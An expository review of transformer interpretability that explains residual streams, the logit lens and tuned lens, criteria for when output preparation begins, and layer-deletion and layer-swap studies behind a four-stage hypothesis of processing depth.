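# Functional stages across transformer depth and where output preparation begins

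## How a transformer builds a prediction, and why the start of output preparation matters

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It reads a stretch of text and gives every word or word-piece in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It does this by passing the text through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, an old model that researchers still experiment on, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Many studies divide the stack into stages. The details vary, but in the last stage, a group of layers usually turns what the earlier layers have computed into one particular next word.

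Output preparation is any activity that selects, weights or formats the next token. Content representation is activity that carries what the text or the task is about, regardless of which word comes next. The boundary between the two is hard to place, in good part because people mean different things when they say that output preparation has begun.

### From text to a score for every token

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which in small GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers. From there on the model keeps one vector at every token position, and the layers change it only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no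 processing of its own; the layers read from it and write back to it. If h_l is the vector that enters layer l at some position, then

h_(l+1) = h_l + (what layer l writes)

In most models, each layer adds to the vectors in two steps. The attention block comes first and is the only place where positions exchange information. Each of its heads (12 per layer in small GPT-2) scores the current and earlier positions for relevance, takes a weighted average of what it extracts from their vectors, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, then works on each position separately. It has a few thousand neurons. Each neuron measures how far the vector points in one direction, passes that number through a simple non-linear function, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the result.

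The final vector is the original embedding plus everything the layers added. Information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

Normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size before each block and again after the last one. Because of this final rescaling, a write's effect on the prediction depends on its size relative to the whole vector. The unembedding, a fixed matrix W_U with one row per vocabulary token, then multiplies the normalised vector to give each token a score, called its logit.

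Since multiplication by W_U is linear, each logit is a sum of contributions from individual components once the final rescaling is known. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, computed these contributions for eighteen models and found a great deal of cancellation. The contributions against the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. In the paper's main model, which is about the size of GPT-2, three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the vector it received, regardless of which token comes next. Much of a layer's write may therefore maintain the residual stream rather than add content or prepare the output, so a large write in a late layer is not enough to show that the layer is preparing the output.

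### One prediction in numbers

For the prompt "The colour of the fourth planet from the sun is" and a toy vocabulary of three tokens, *red*, *blue* and *Mars*, a model's final logits might be 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exponentials here are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

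The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Lowering the logit of *blue* from 1 to −1 raises the probability of *red* from 0.665 to 0.844, even though the logit of *red* stays the same. A component can therefore make a token more likely just by lowering the logits of other tokens.

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_i ln p_i, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0.83 for this example. The minimum is 0, when one token has all the probability, and the maximum for three tokens is ln 3, or 1.10.

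Now suppose that somebody decodes a middle layer of the same model and gets logits of 1, 0 and 2 for the same three tokens. The probabilities become 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665, with *Mars* in front. The entropy is still 0.83, so this readout is exactly as decided as the final one, but about a different word. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence picks up the difference. With p as the final distribution and q as the middle one,

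KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i) = 0.665 + 0.245 − 0.180 = 0.73

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It also depends on their order, and reversing them in the example gives KL(q‖p) = 1.00. When entropy falls from layer to layer, the readout's probability is becoming more concentrated. When KL divergence from the final output falls, the readout is getting closer to that output. Either change can look like the start of output preparation, but the example shows that one measure can't replace the other.

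### A precedent in consciousness science

Consciousness researchers have a similar problem separating perception from report. To find the brain activity that goes with seeing something, they compare trials on which people report a stimulus with trials on which they report nothing. But a person who saw the stimulus also keeps it in memory and gets ready to answer a question about it, so the comparison picks up preparation for the report as well as perception. Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, liken this to checking whether a refrigerator light is on when the door is closed, since every check opens the door. No-report paradigms are designed to avoid this problem by showing people the stimulus without requiring them to report it at the time.

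Pitts and colleagues showed people shapes and coloured lines for either 16 milliseconds, too short to notice, or 300 milliseconds, long enough that everyone noticed them. A pattern then masked the stimulus. The task depended on the shapes in some blocks of trials and on the colours in others. In electrical recordings from 18 people, stimuli that they saw but did not need for the task produced a negative wave towards the back of the head after about 200 to 240 milliseconds. Stimuli that they saw and needed produced the same wave, followed by a large positive wave, the P3b, at about 380 to 480 milliseconds. The later wave seems to reflect using the percept for a report. The experiment could not settle whether the earlier wave reflects awareness or attention to an object. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) add in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* that the method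 often relies on the absence of an effect, which is hard to interpret when the instrument may have missed a small one.

The same method can be used on language models without taking a view on whether they are conscious. The fit is imperfect because a model computes a next-token distribution at every position, so an experimenter cannot remove the report. The experimenter can instead make the next word irrelevant to the content of interest, or change the internal state directly and see which outputs follow. Popular tools for reading internal states can also make a state look like output preparation when it isn't. Vocabulary decoders such as the logit lens, which applies W_U to a middle layer, describe any state as a ranked list of output tokens, whether or not the model was about to output any of them.

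### Three criteria for "output preparation has begun"

Studies that draw a boundary between stages do not always explain what would make it the right one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates middle "workspace" layers from late "motor" layers. According to the paper, the late boundary was identified empirically, somewhat after the fact, and without a principled definition of what makes a representation workspace or motor. Studies in this literature use three criteria, often without naming them, and these can place the boundary at very different depths in the same model.

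The **readability** criterion is met when the next token can be decoded from the state. It is the easiest criterion to satisfy, and the result depends heavily on the decoder. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a separate map for each layer to reproduce the model's final distribution by minimizing KL divergence. In two models of 32 billion parameters, the map ranked the eventual token first at about 20% of positions from layer 1 onwards. The plain unembedding, applied to the same states, recovered almost no eventual tokens until the last phase of the network.

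Being able to read the next token from the state at layer 1 with a trained map doesn't show that output preparation starts there. Elhage and colleagues point out that even a transformer with no layers can predict the next token from the current one, because some pairs are so common ("Barack" and then "Obama"). A trained map can learn these pairs itself, so it can succeed whenever the state contains enough information to predict the token, even if the model has not yet begun to predict it.

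In the format stage, the model has to express the next token in the coordinates that the unembedding reads. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) tested this in 12-layer GPT-2-type models by passing each block's write to the residual stream through the final normalisation and W_U, then measuring the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final logits. An angle of 90° means that the write, as read through the unembedding, has no bearing on the final answer. Attention writes stayed between 75° and 96° at every depth. MLP writes stayed near 85° through most of the network, then fell to about 55° over the last four layers. The final prediction became the top-ranked token and stayed there from layer 9.2 on average, though at 39% of positions this happened only in the last layer.

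Oskin also asked whether the model rotates its earlier content into output coordinates or writes the answer afresh. The best-fitting rotation captured only 38% of the change over the layers where the answer appears, which favours fresh writing. This gives the format criterion some support, because it suggests that a distinct event happens late in the network. But the criterion is a matter of degree. With 50,257 token rows in a space of 768 dimensions, hardly any direction is perpendicular to all of them, so researchers must choose how small an angle has to be to count. The models tested were also small and shared a single design.

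A state is **dedicated** to output when changing it alters the model's current output but not what the model can use for anything else. Establishing this requires intervening on the state, since decoding alone is not enough. The test is demanding because later layers at the same position can use the state, and so can later positions, through attention. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained models with the learning signal from later tokens cut off, so that no position could learn to prepare for the ones after it. On an artificial task that rewards advance computation, this raised the error in one setting from 0.016 to 0.97, where always answering zero would score 1.26. On ordinary text, performance dropped much less in a model of GPT-2's size, and the drop was more noticeable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

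The small model seems to compute features for the current token that happen to be the ones later tokens need, which Wu and colleagues call "breadcrumbs". If so, most of what feeds the current prediction is also useful later, and showing that a state drives the next token does not show that it serves only that prediction. Some components come closer to serving only the current prediction. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin kept only the few components that carry a prediction and switched off the others at that position. This damaged the prediction a quarter as much as keeping a random set of the same size. The two sets did equally well on each of the next 512 tokens, so the chosen components had no special value for later text.

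Even that covers only one kind of other use. No finite list of tests can confirm that a computation is dedicated to preparing output, though finding a single other use would refute it. The last layer is an exception because the architecture guarantees that it has no other use. Attention at later positions reads the vector that enters the last layer, never the one that leaves it, so whatever that layer writes can affect later text only through the token the model chooses. Output preparation in this strict sense therefore starts no later than the last layer.

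In the planet prompt, a state can meet one of the three criteria without meeting the others. Suppose that halfway through the layers the model has identified *Mars* but has computed nothing yet about colour. A trained decoder may still read *red* from the state, because Mars and red appear together in text, so the state meets the readability criterion. It doesn't meet the format criterion, because it has no component along the row for *red* in W_U. The state isn't dedicated either, because replacing Mars with Neptune changes the answer to *blue* but also changes anything else a later sentence might draw from the same state, such as the number of moons.

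Some layers later, an MLP block adds a vector along the row for *red*, which also meets the format criterion. But if the text goes on to explain the colour, later positions may attend to this one and use *red* to bring up rust. Changes that affect only the spelling of this one word occur only near the top, such as when a layer favours *red* over *Red*.

Dedication can also come before the token is readable. A state that encodes "one lower-case word goes here" might serve only the present position and contain no trace of *red*. It counts as output preparation because it specifies the form of the coming token, but a search for the token itself would miss it. Only format without readability is impossible, because applying W_U is itself a way of decoding.

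*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a real example in Claude. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. When the researchers swapped its internal direction for *spider* with the one for *ant*, the answer became 6. Across a set of such two-step questions, swapping the unspoken intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Swapping *France* for *China* changed the model's answers about capital, language and continent, as expected of an internal state that is not dedicated to one output. The swaps often failed, however. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the matching answer ranked first in 76, or in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Number words did especially badly, and the researchers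 could not tell whether the model handles small numbers by a different mechanism or whether they had used the wrong directions for those words.

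## Reading predictions from intermediate layers with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The final normalisation and unembedding also work on earlier residual-stream vectors, which have the same number of entries as the last one. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, and called the method the logit lens. If h_l is the vector that enters layer l, the readout is

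p_l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

where norm is the model's own final normalisation. The lens needs no training. It amounts to deleting layer l and every layer above it, so p_l is the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, describe each readout as a partial sum of everything the layers have written so far.

### What the logit lens showed in GPT-2

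nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and drew the results as grids, with a column for each token and a row for every second layer. One grid shows the top-ranked token in each cell. Another shows how highly each layer's readout ranks the token that the model finally chooses, and a third shows the KL divergence between each readout and the final distribution.

In the lowest layers, the top tokens are often nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers give shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, then better guesses, though some of these phases are sometimes missing. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early readout is "oreceptor", and later layers settle on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the readout goes from "million" to a comma and never settles on the correct "billion". At most token positions, the model's eventual choice is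 near the top by the middle layers, even where the order of the leading candidates is still wrong.

nostalgebraist had expected the lower layers to resemble the input and the upper layers to resemble the output, with a gradual flip in between. Instead the intermediate readouts "almost never look like the input". After a single layer, the distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input token. The post suggests, more speculatively, that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", which would mean that it converts its input into a predicted output at once and spends the remaining layers refining it. Output preparation would then start at about the first layer.

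An addendum to the post weakens this claim. When nostalgebraist measured KL divergence from the input instead of from the output, the jump after the first layer was much smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,257. In a text that uses the word "plasma" twice, the first "plasma" kept an especially high rank, and the model predicted the second one only in its last layers. GPT-2 evidently kept information about the input token that the grids of top-ranked tokens did not show.

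The logit lens would give meaningless readouts from the middle layers if a model rotated its vectors at every layer, which it could do without changing its output. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, which tends to keep the coordinates the same from layer to layer. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both are tendencies, and a model can depart from them.

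### A readout over three layers

In a toy version of the planet prompt, the residual stream has two dimensions, the rows of W_U are (3, 0) for *red*, (−2, 1) for *blue* and (0, 3) for *Mars*, and normalisation rescales every vector to length 1. The vector after layer 1 is (−4, 3). Layer 2 adds (7, 1), giving (3, 4), and layer 3 adds (2, −4), giving (5, 0).

| After layer | Normalised vector | Logits (*red*, *blue*, *Mars*) | Probabilities | KL divergence of the final output from the readout |
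|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −2.4, 2.2, 1.8 | 0.006, 0.595, 0.399 | 4.66 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8, −0.4, 2.4 | 0.341, 0.038, 0.621 | 0.83 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 3, −2, 0 | 0.947, 0.006, 0.047 | 0 |

Even with a fixed decoder, the depth at which the answer "appears" depends on the measure used. The top token goes from *blue* to *Mars* and becomes *red* only at layer 3. But layer 2 raises the logit of *red* from −2.4 to 1.8 and accounts for about four fifths of the fall in KL divergence.

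The readout at layer 1 is harder to interpret. *Blue* could be an early guess at the colour, or the model could be using the direction (−4, 3) to represent that the sentence is about a planet, and this direction lies close to the row for *blue* by coincidence. The readout would be the same in both cases, because every vector has some top-ranked token.

### Why the logit lens fails in early layers and in some models

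GPT-2's early readouts may be nonsense because the model has not yet formed a prediction, but results from other models suggest that the decoder can also be the cause. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) ran the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B and got nothing interpretable before layer 21 of 32. In more than half the layers of BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token was often the input token. This is the opposite of what nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2, so the input token does not disappear from the readouts in all transformers.

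Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens is biased toward some tokens regardless of the text. They averaged its predictions over a large sample of text and compared the result with the average of the model's final outputs. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would match. In GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers (a bit is 0.69 of the natural-log units in the table above). By the same measure, the final outputs of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits. Part of the change in a readout from one layer to the next may therefore come from a decrease in this bias rather than from the text.

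The logit lens's errors have two proposed causes. First, the lens treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing, but they may add much the same vector on every input, and the unembedding may depend on that vector. Second, the coordinates of the hidden vectors drift across layers. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two dimensions with enormous variance, and even without those two, the pattern of variation in the vectors changes steadily with depth. It often changes sharply at the last layer, whose coordinates W_U is built to decode.

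In 2021 nostalgebraist tried to fix the logit lens by passing the intermediate vector through the model's last layer before decoding it. This helped only partly on GPT-Neo.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues dealt with both causes by training a small correction for each layer:

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The matrix A_l translates the coordinates of layer l into those of the final layer, and the vector b_l stands in for whatever the remaining layers add on average. The pair makes up the layer's translator. The model and its unembedding stay fixed. Training starts from A_l = identity and b_l = 0, which is the logit lens, and adjusts both to minimise

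average over text of KL(p_final ‖ p_l)

In GPT-2 small, each tuned lens translator has 590,592 parameters, compared with 38.6 million for a new unembedding at each layer. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators took less than an hour to train on a machine with eight GPUs.

In the toy model, a rotation that maps (−4, 3) to (5, 0) would change the layer-1 readout from *blue* at 0.595 to *red* at 0.947. Training would produce that rotation if vectors like (−4, 3) usually came before *red*, even if the model had only identified the planet by that layer.

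The translator is trained to match the model's own final distribution, so learning facts that aren't reflected in the model's output doesn't lower its loss. Belrose and colleagues chose this target because probes trained on correct labels can learn such extra information. The translator can still produce a prediction that the model hasn't yet computed at that layer, because anticipating the later layers does lower its loss.

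The paper tests the method on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT, Pythia, BLOOM and LLaMA. It measures quality mainly by perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise at the true next token, which equals n for a model that spreads its probability evenly over n tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every case, removed most of the bias, and gave sensible readouts for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A translator trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other researchers made by training LLaMA 13B further. On general text, their KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of translators trained on Vicuna itself.

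### Do the lens and the model use the same directions?

A trained decoder can succeed by using features that the model ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues first searched for the direction in the residual stream whose erasure most changed the tuned lens's output, measured by KL divergence. They erased a direction by setting the vector's component along it to its average over the dataset. They then repeated the search for more directions, each orthogonal to those already found. Finally, they erased each direction inside the model and ran the remaining layers.

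At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens overall, and even the least important directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

A second experiment, in Pythia 160M, tested whether changing the vector shifted the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution the same way. The researchers replaced the part of the vector that lay along the ten most important directions with the same part from an unrelated text. Agreement was better in later layers, and it was somewhat better with the tuned lens than with the logit lens at every layer.

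These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens depends on features the model does not use. They are weaker evidence that the model has already begun to prepare its output at the layer being tested, because later layers process the altered vector before the effect is measured. If an early layer has only identified *Mars*, erasing the *Mars* direction will lower the probability of *red* in both the lens and the model, even though that direction carries only content and no output preparation.

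### Each layer as a revision of a running guess

The two lenses suggest a picture in which the model holds a provisional prediction from early on and every layer improves it a little. Belrose and colleagues call this iterative inference, a term that Jastrzębski and colleagues had used in 2017 for image classifiers. The argument for it begins with the loss, the number that training reduces. A small write F_j changes the loss by about the product of F_j and the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Adding up the writes from layer i to the last layer gives

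loss(h_final) ≈ loss(h_i) + Σ_j F_j · ∇loss(h_j)

Training therefore pushes the layers towards writes with a negative product, each of which lowers the loss a little by itself.

To test this, Belrose and colleagues computed the cosine between the write and the gradient at each layer of Pythia 6.9B, on about 16 million tokens. It was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer, so the layers usually move the prediction in the right direction. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, though random vectors of the same dimension would rarely exceed 0.0006. Since 0.05 squared is 0.0025, at most 0.25% of a write's squared length lies along the gradient. Nearly all of a layer's output could therefore serve some other purpose, which is compatible with a long stretch of layers that mainly build content.

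The tuned lens trains each layer's translator to match the model's final output, and vectors from later layers generally contain more of the information that determines that output. The lens would therefore show steady progress toward the final output in any model that gathers information gradually, so this progress is not strong evidence that the model keeps a running guess.

The prediction read from intermediate layers can also become less accurate with depth. When Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models a classification task with wrongly labelled examples in the prompt, the readout's accuracy peaked at an early layer and then fell to chance by the last layer. The later layers moved the prediction closer to the model's final answer, which the wrong labels had made less accurate.

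Iterative inference suggests a natural way to measure when a model's prediction settles. Belrose and colleagues define prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top-ranked token no longer changes. In Pythia 12B, questions with greater prediction depth also tended to have answers that settled later in training. This correlation was positive on all eleven tasks they report when measured with the tuned lens, from 0.16 to 0.66, but ranged from −0.34 to 0.62 with the logit lens.

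Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) develop the idea into "guess-then-refine" in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* They applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using Wikipedia text. After the first layer of Pythia, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. About 80% of those early guesses had changed by the final output, as had nearly all early guesses of rare tokens.

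It is unclear whether these guesses come from the model or the translator. When a hidden state carries little information about the next token, a translator trained to minimise KL divergence does best by predicting common tokens. Gupta and colleagues trained a lens in which the most common token had a thousandth of its usual influence on training, and that token still dominated the early readouts. The pattern is therefore not simply due to the token's frequency during training. However, a state with hardly any information about the next token would produce the same readout, so the result does not show that the early layers have selected a token.

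Their patching experiment does not depend on the lens. They took the vector at the answer position of a sentiment question, answered "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while Pythia was answering a multiple-choice question. Pythia still answered A, B, C or D when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a layer past a transition zone. The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first showed the valid options occupying all the top ranks. So from that depth on, the vector at this position determines the kind of answer the model gives, and the remaining layers no longer correct it using the rest of the prompt.

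### How researchers use the two lenses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now routinely use both lenses, usually to find the layer where a particular word becomes more or less probable. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), for instance, studies prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. In the 28-layer model it examines, the forbidden word had almost no probability under the logit lens through layer 21, then began to rise at layer 22. The probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model obeyed the instruction, but kept rising when it disobeyed. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) similarly uses the logit lens to find where a model counting letters loses the correct answer.

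Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, distinguishes the layer where the correct answer first ranks top from the layer after which it stays there. On questions about a set of documents, the gap between these layers was widest when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt. The answer first ranked top at about the same layer wherever the document was, so the model seems to settle later on middle-document questions only if settling is defined by the second layer.

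The tuned lens has similar uses. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) applies it to models that give in to a user's opinion while reasoning. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) uses it to test whether models commit later to answers that turn out wrong. Across five models and a range of datasets, 97% of the correlations between later commitment and wrong answers were positive, but 80% were below 0.3, so the depth at which a model commits is a weak predictor of whether any one answer is right.

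Few studies run both lenses on newer models, and their results are mixed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) has the most detailed comparison, using five kinds of prompt with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "2 + 5 =". In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens never ranked the correct answer first in layers 0 to 15, and its accuracy rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it likewise gave no correct top predictions for the first 70 to 80% of the depth, and then its accuracy rose sharply. With the tuned lens, correct answers appeared 2 to 5 layers earlier. At layer 22 of Gemma, the tuned lens was right on 70% of geography questions, compared with 26% for the logit lens.

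A small neural network in place of the linear map found some answers much earlier still. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," it recovered more than half of the answers at layer 1, while the logit lens did not reach a tenth until layer 19. Billa takes this gap to mean that the model holds the answer early on in a nonlinear form. A simpler possibility for this kind of prompt is that the small network itself may have learned that Thursday follows Wednesday, just as a trained map can learn to follow "Barack" with "Obama".

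Billa then compared how well the two lenses identify the best layer for an intervention. For each kind of prompt, Billa took the average vector for prompts with one chosen answer, subtracted the average for the other prompts, and added the difference to the vectors of those other prompts. The layer with the best logit-lens accuracy was also the best or nearly the best layer for raising the probability of the chosen answer in four of the five cases. The tuned lens picked the best layer only for geography, where the logit lens failed almost completely. For analogies, the layer it picked gave 8% of the greatest possible effect, and for arithmetic, it slightly lowered the probability of the chosen answer. Some of these comparisons rest on very little data, since only three analogy prompts and four word-transformation prompts had the chosen answer. The result still makes sense, because a vector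 that changes the next token with little help from later layers has to point in a direction that W_U reads, which is what the logit lens measures.

Billa reports that logit-lens accuracy drops at the last layer, nearly to zero for geography in a Qwen model, and attributes this to a mismatch in normalisation. But the readout after the last layer is by definition the model's own output, so it can't be less accurate than the model. The code may have normalised a vector that the model had already normalised. *Semantic Gravity Wells* guards against this by applying the final normalisation only once and checking on every prompt that the last readout equals the model's output.

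Other comparisons show that results vary with the model and the input. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) found that the two lenses broadly agree in GPT-2 Small, with accuracy rising by 1 to 2 percentage points per layer at first and by 5 to 6 points per layer in layers 7 to 9. *LatentLens* (2026) compared the lenses at image positions in four models that accept images. The tuned lens did better than the logit lens in one model, by 1.8 percentage points, and worse in the other three. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) uses the logit lens to compute a score at each layer, which it calls loudness. The score peaks at layer 13 in GPT-OSS-20B, but in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B it is flat from layer 0 to layer 33, so it gives no information about depth.

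Readouts also contain information beyond the coming answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three vision-language models and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Simple classifiers could recover much about the picture that the question had not mentioned, using only the tuned lens's scores for two answer tokens across layers. A lens may therefore decode a state only as "yes" or "no" even when the state contains much other information.

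In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat both lenses as correlational tools, which recover information from a state without testing how the model uses it. They add that the tuned lens may hide intermediate steps because it is trained to bring every readout closer to the final answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, notes that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

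### Where each lens would put the start of output preparation

The logit lens measures format, because it registers a token only to the extent that the vector already lies along that token's row of W_U. If output preparation starts when the correct token first ranks top under the lens, it starts at about 70 to 80% of the depth in Billa's four transformers. The forbidden words in *Semantic Gravity Wells* begin to rise at a similar point, layer 22 of 28. nostalgebraist used a looser standard that also counted plausible but wrong tokens, and by that standard GPT-2 was in output space almost from the first layer. The logit lens can show that the answer has reached the output coordinates by a certain layer, but as Kongmanee notes, a poor readout does not show that the answer is missing from the state.

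The tuned lens measures how well a linear map can read the output from an intermediate state. In Billa's data, it moves the estimated start of output preparation 2 to 5 layers earlier, and for common tokens it moves the start to the first layer, as in Gupta and colleagues' results. The depth it gives is best interpreted as the point where the output becomes predictable from the state.

Neither lens tests whether a state is used only for the output, and the interventions that accompany them don't show this either. Belrose and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, and Billa all changed a state and looked at the resulting prediction or answer, but didn't check whether the model also used that state for something else.

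## Deleting and swapping layers, and the four-stage hypothesis

The lenses decode a layer's vector without changing the model. Another way to study a layer is to delete it or run it out of order, then measure how much the output changes. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this to one layer at a time in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. From the results and several other measurements, they proposed that transformers work in four stages, the last two of which prepare the output.

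The 2025 version of their paper covers 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 12 to 48 layers and 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The test text is a million tokens from random sequences of the Pile, a large public text collection. The main deletion and swap results come from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models.

Deleting layer l, also known as zero ablation, sets its write to zero, so h_(l+1) = h_l and the next layer receives layer l's input. Swapping runs layer l+1 before layer l. For example, swapping layers 3 and 4 changes the order 1-2-3-4-5 to 1-2-4-3-5, while deleting layer 3 gives 1-2-4-5. Lad and colleagues did not retrain after either change. They recorded the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs, the loss, the entropy, how often the top-ranked token stayed the same, and scores on three benchmarks.

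After a layer was deleted or swapped, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at ranking the right next token first. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting it or swapping it with the second wrecked every model's predictions. Those changes made the models spread their probability over many tokens rather than concentrate it on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

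Belrose and colleagues had also deleted layers for the tuned lens paper. Only the first layer mattered much, since deleting any other barely raised perplexity. The evidence that the first layer is special is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the last one is.

Lad and colleagues explain the first layer's importance by treating it as an extension of the embedding that moves each token into the coordinates the later layers use. Without it, every later layer receives vectors unlike any it received in training. They also describe the first layer as a function of the current token alone, but this is too strong because its attention heads can draw on earlier tokens. Either way, the collapse concerns the input end of the network and is not evidence about where output preparation starts.

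### Why swapping does less harm than deleting

In the middle of the stack, swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one. The reason is easiest to see by writing out the sums. If a vector x enters layer f and then layer g, the results are

normal order: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

swapped: x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

f deleted: x + g(x)

Deleting layer f removes everything it adds to the residual stream. Swapping f with another layer keeps both layers' outputs, and each layer's output changes only to the extent that the other layer's output alters its input.

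Suppose x has two entries and starts at (1, 1). Layer f adds 0.2 times the first entry to the second, and g adds 0.1 times the second entry to the first. The normal order, f then g, gives (1.12, 1.2), the swapped order gives (1.1, 1.22), and deleting f gives (1.1, 1). The swap moves the result by about 0.03 and the deletion by about 0.20.

The two layers in this example do entirely different things, yet swapping them hardly matters. Robustness to swapping shows that neighbouring layers depend little on each other's outputs, but each layer can still have its own function. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, tests these two properties separately. *Interchange* is the swap described above, while *replacement* overwrites one layer's weights with a copy of another's, so that one function runs twice and the other not at all. Replacement did at least as much damage as interchange for every model and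 pair of layers that Garcia tested.

Garcia measured replacement for all 276 pairs of layers in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. The KL divergence was below 0.10 for 98 of them, and nine of the ten most interchangeable pairs lay within layers 4 to 8. The paper reports that all neighbouring pairs except the first two layers fall below 0.10, but also that every pair involving the last layer exceeds 2.0. These claims contradict each other for the last two layers, so the result doesn't help to decide whether GPT-2 is an exception.

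### The four proposed stages

The table sets out the hypothesis. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of such a set.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Collapse without the first layer; attention mostly to nearby tokens | First few layers |
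| Feature engineering | Builds features of meaning from the context | Word meaning becomes easier to decode; the logit lens remains undecided | Up to about the midpoint |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns those features into candidate next tokens | Logit-lens entropy and KL divergence fall; prediction neurons appear | Midpoint to about 90% |
| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and unlikely tokens | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons; MLP writes grow | Roughly the last 10% |

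To test for detokenization, Lad and colleagues measured how much attention each layer pays to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. Early layers attend mostly to the nearest tokens, and this weakens with depth. They also built 16-token sequences whose last four tokens make up a single word, such as "refurbishments". In one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, the last piece of the word attended most strongly to the first piece, which did not happen on control sequences. This is good evidence that some early heads assemble words, but one head isn't enough to show that the early layers mostly do this.

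The evidence for the next two stages comes largely from the logit lens. Lad and colleagues applied it after every layer and measured the entropy of the readout and its KL divergence from the final output. The entropy stays high through the early and middle layers (the maximum for GPT-2's vocabulary is 15.6 bits). Both measures decline steadily from around the midpoint, which they interpret as the model gradually converging on an output.

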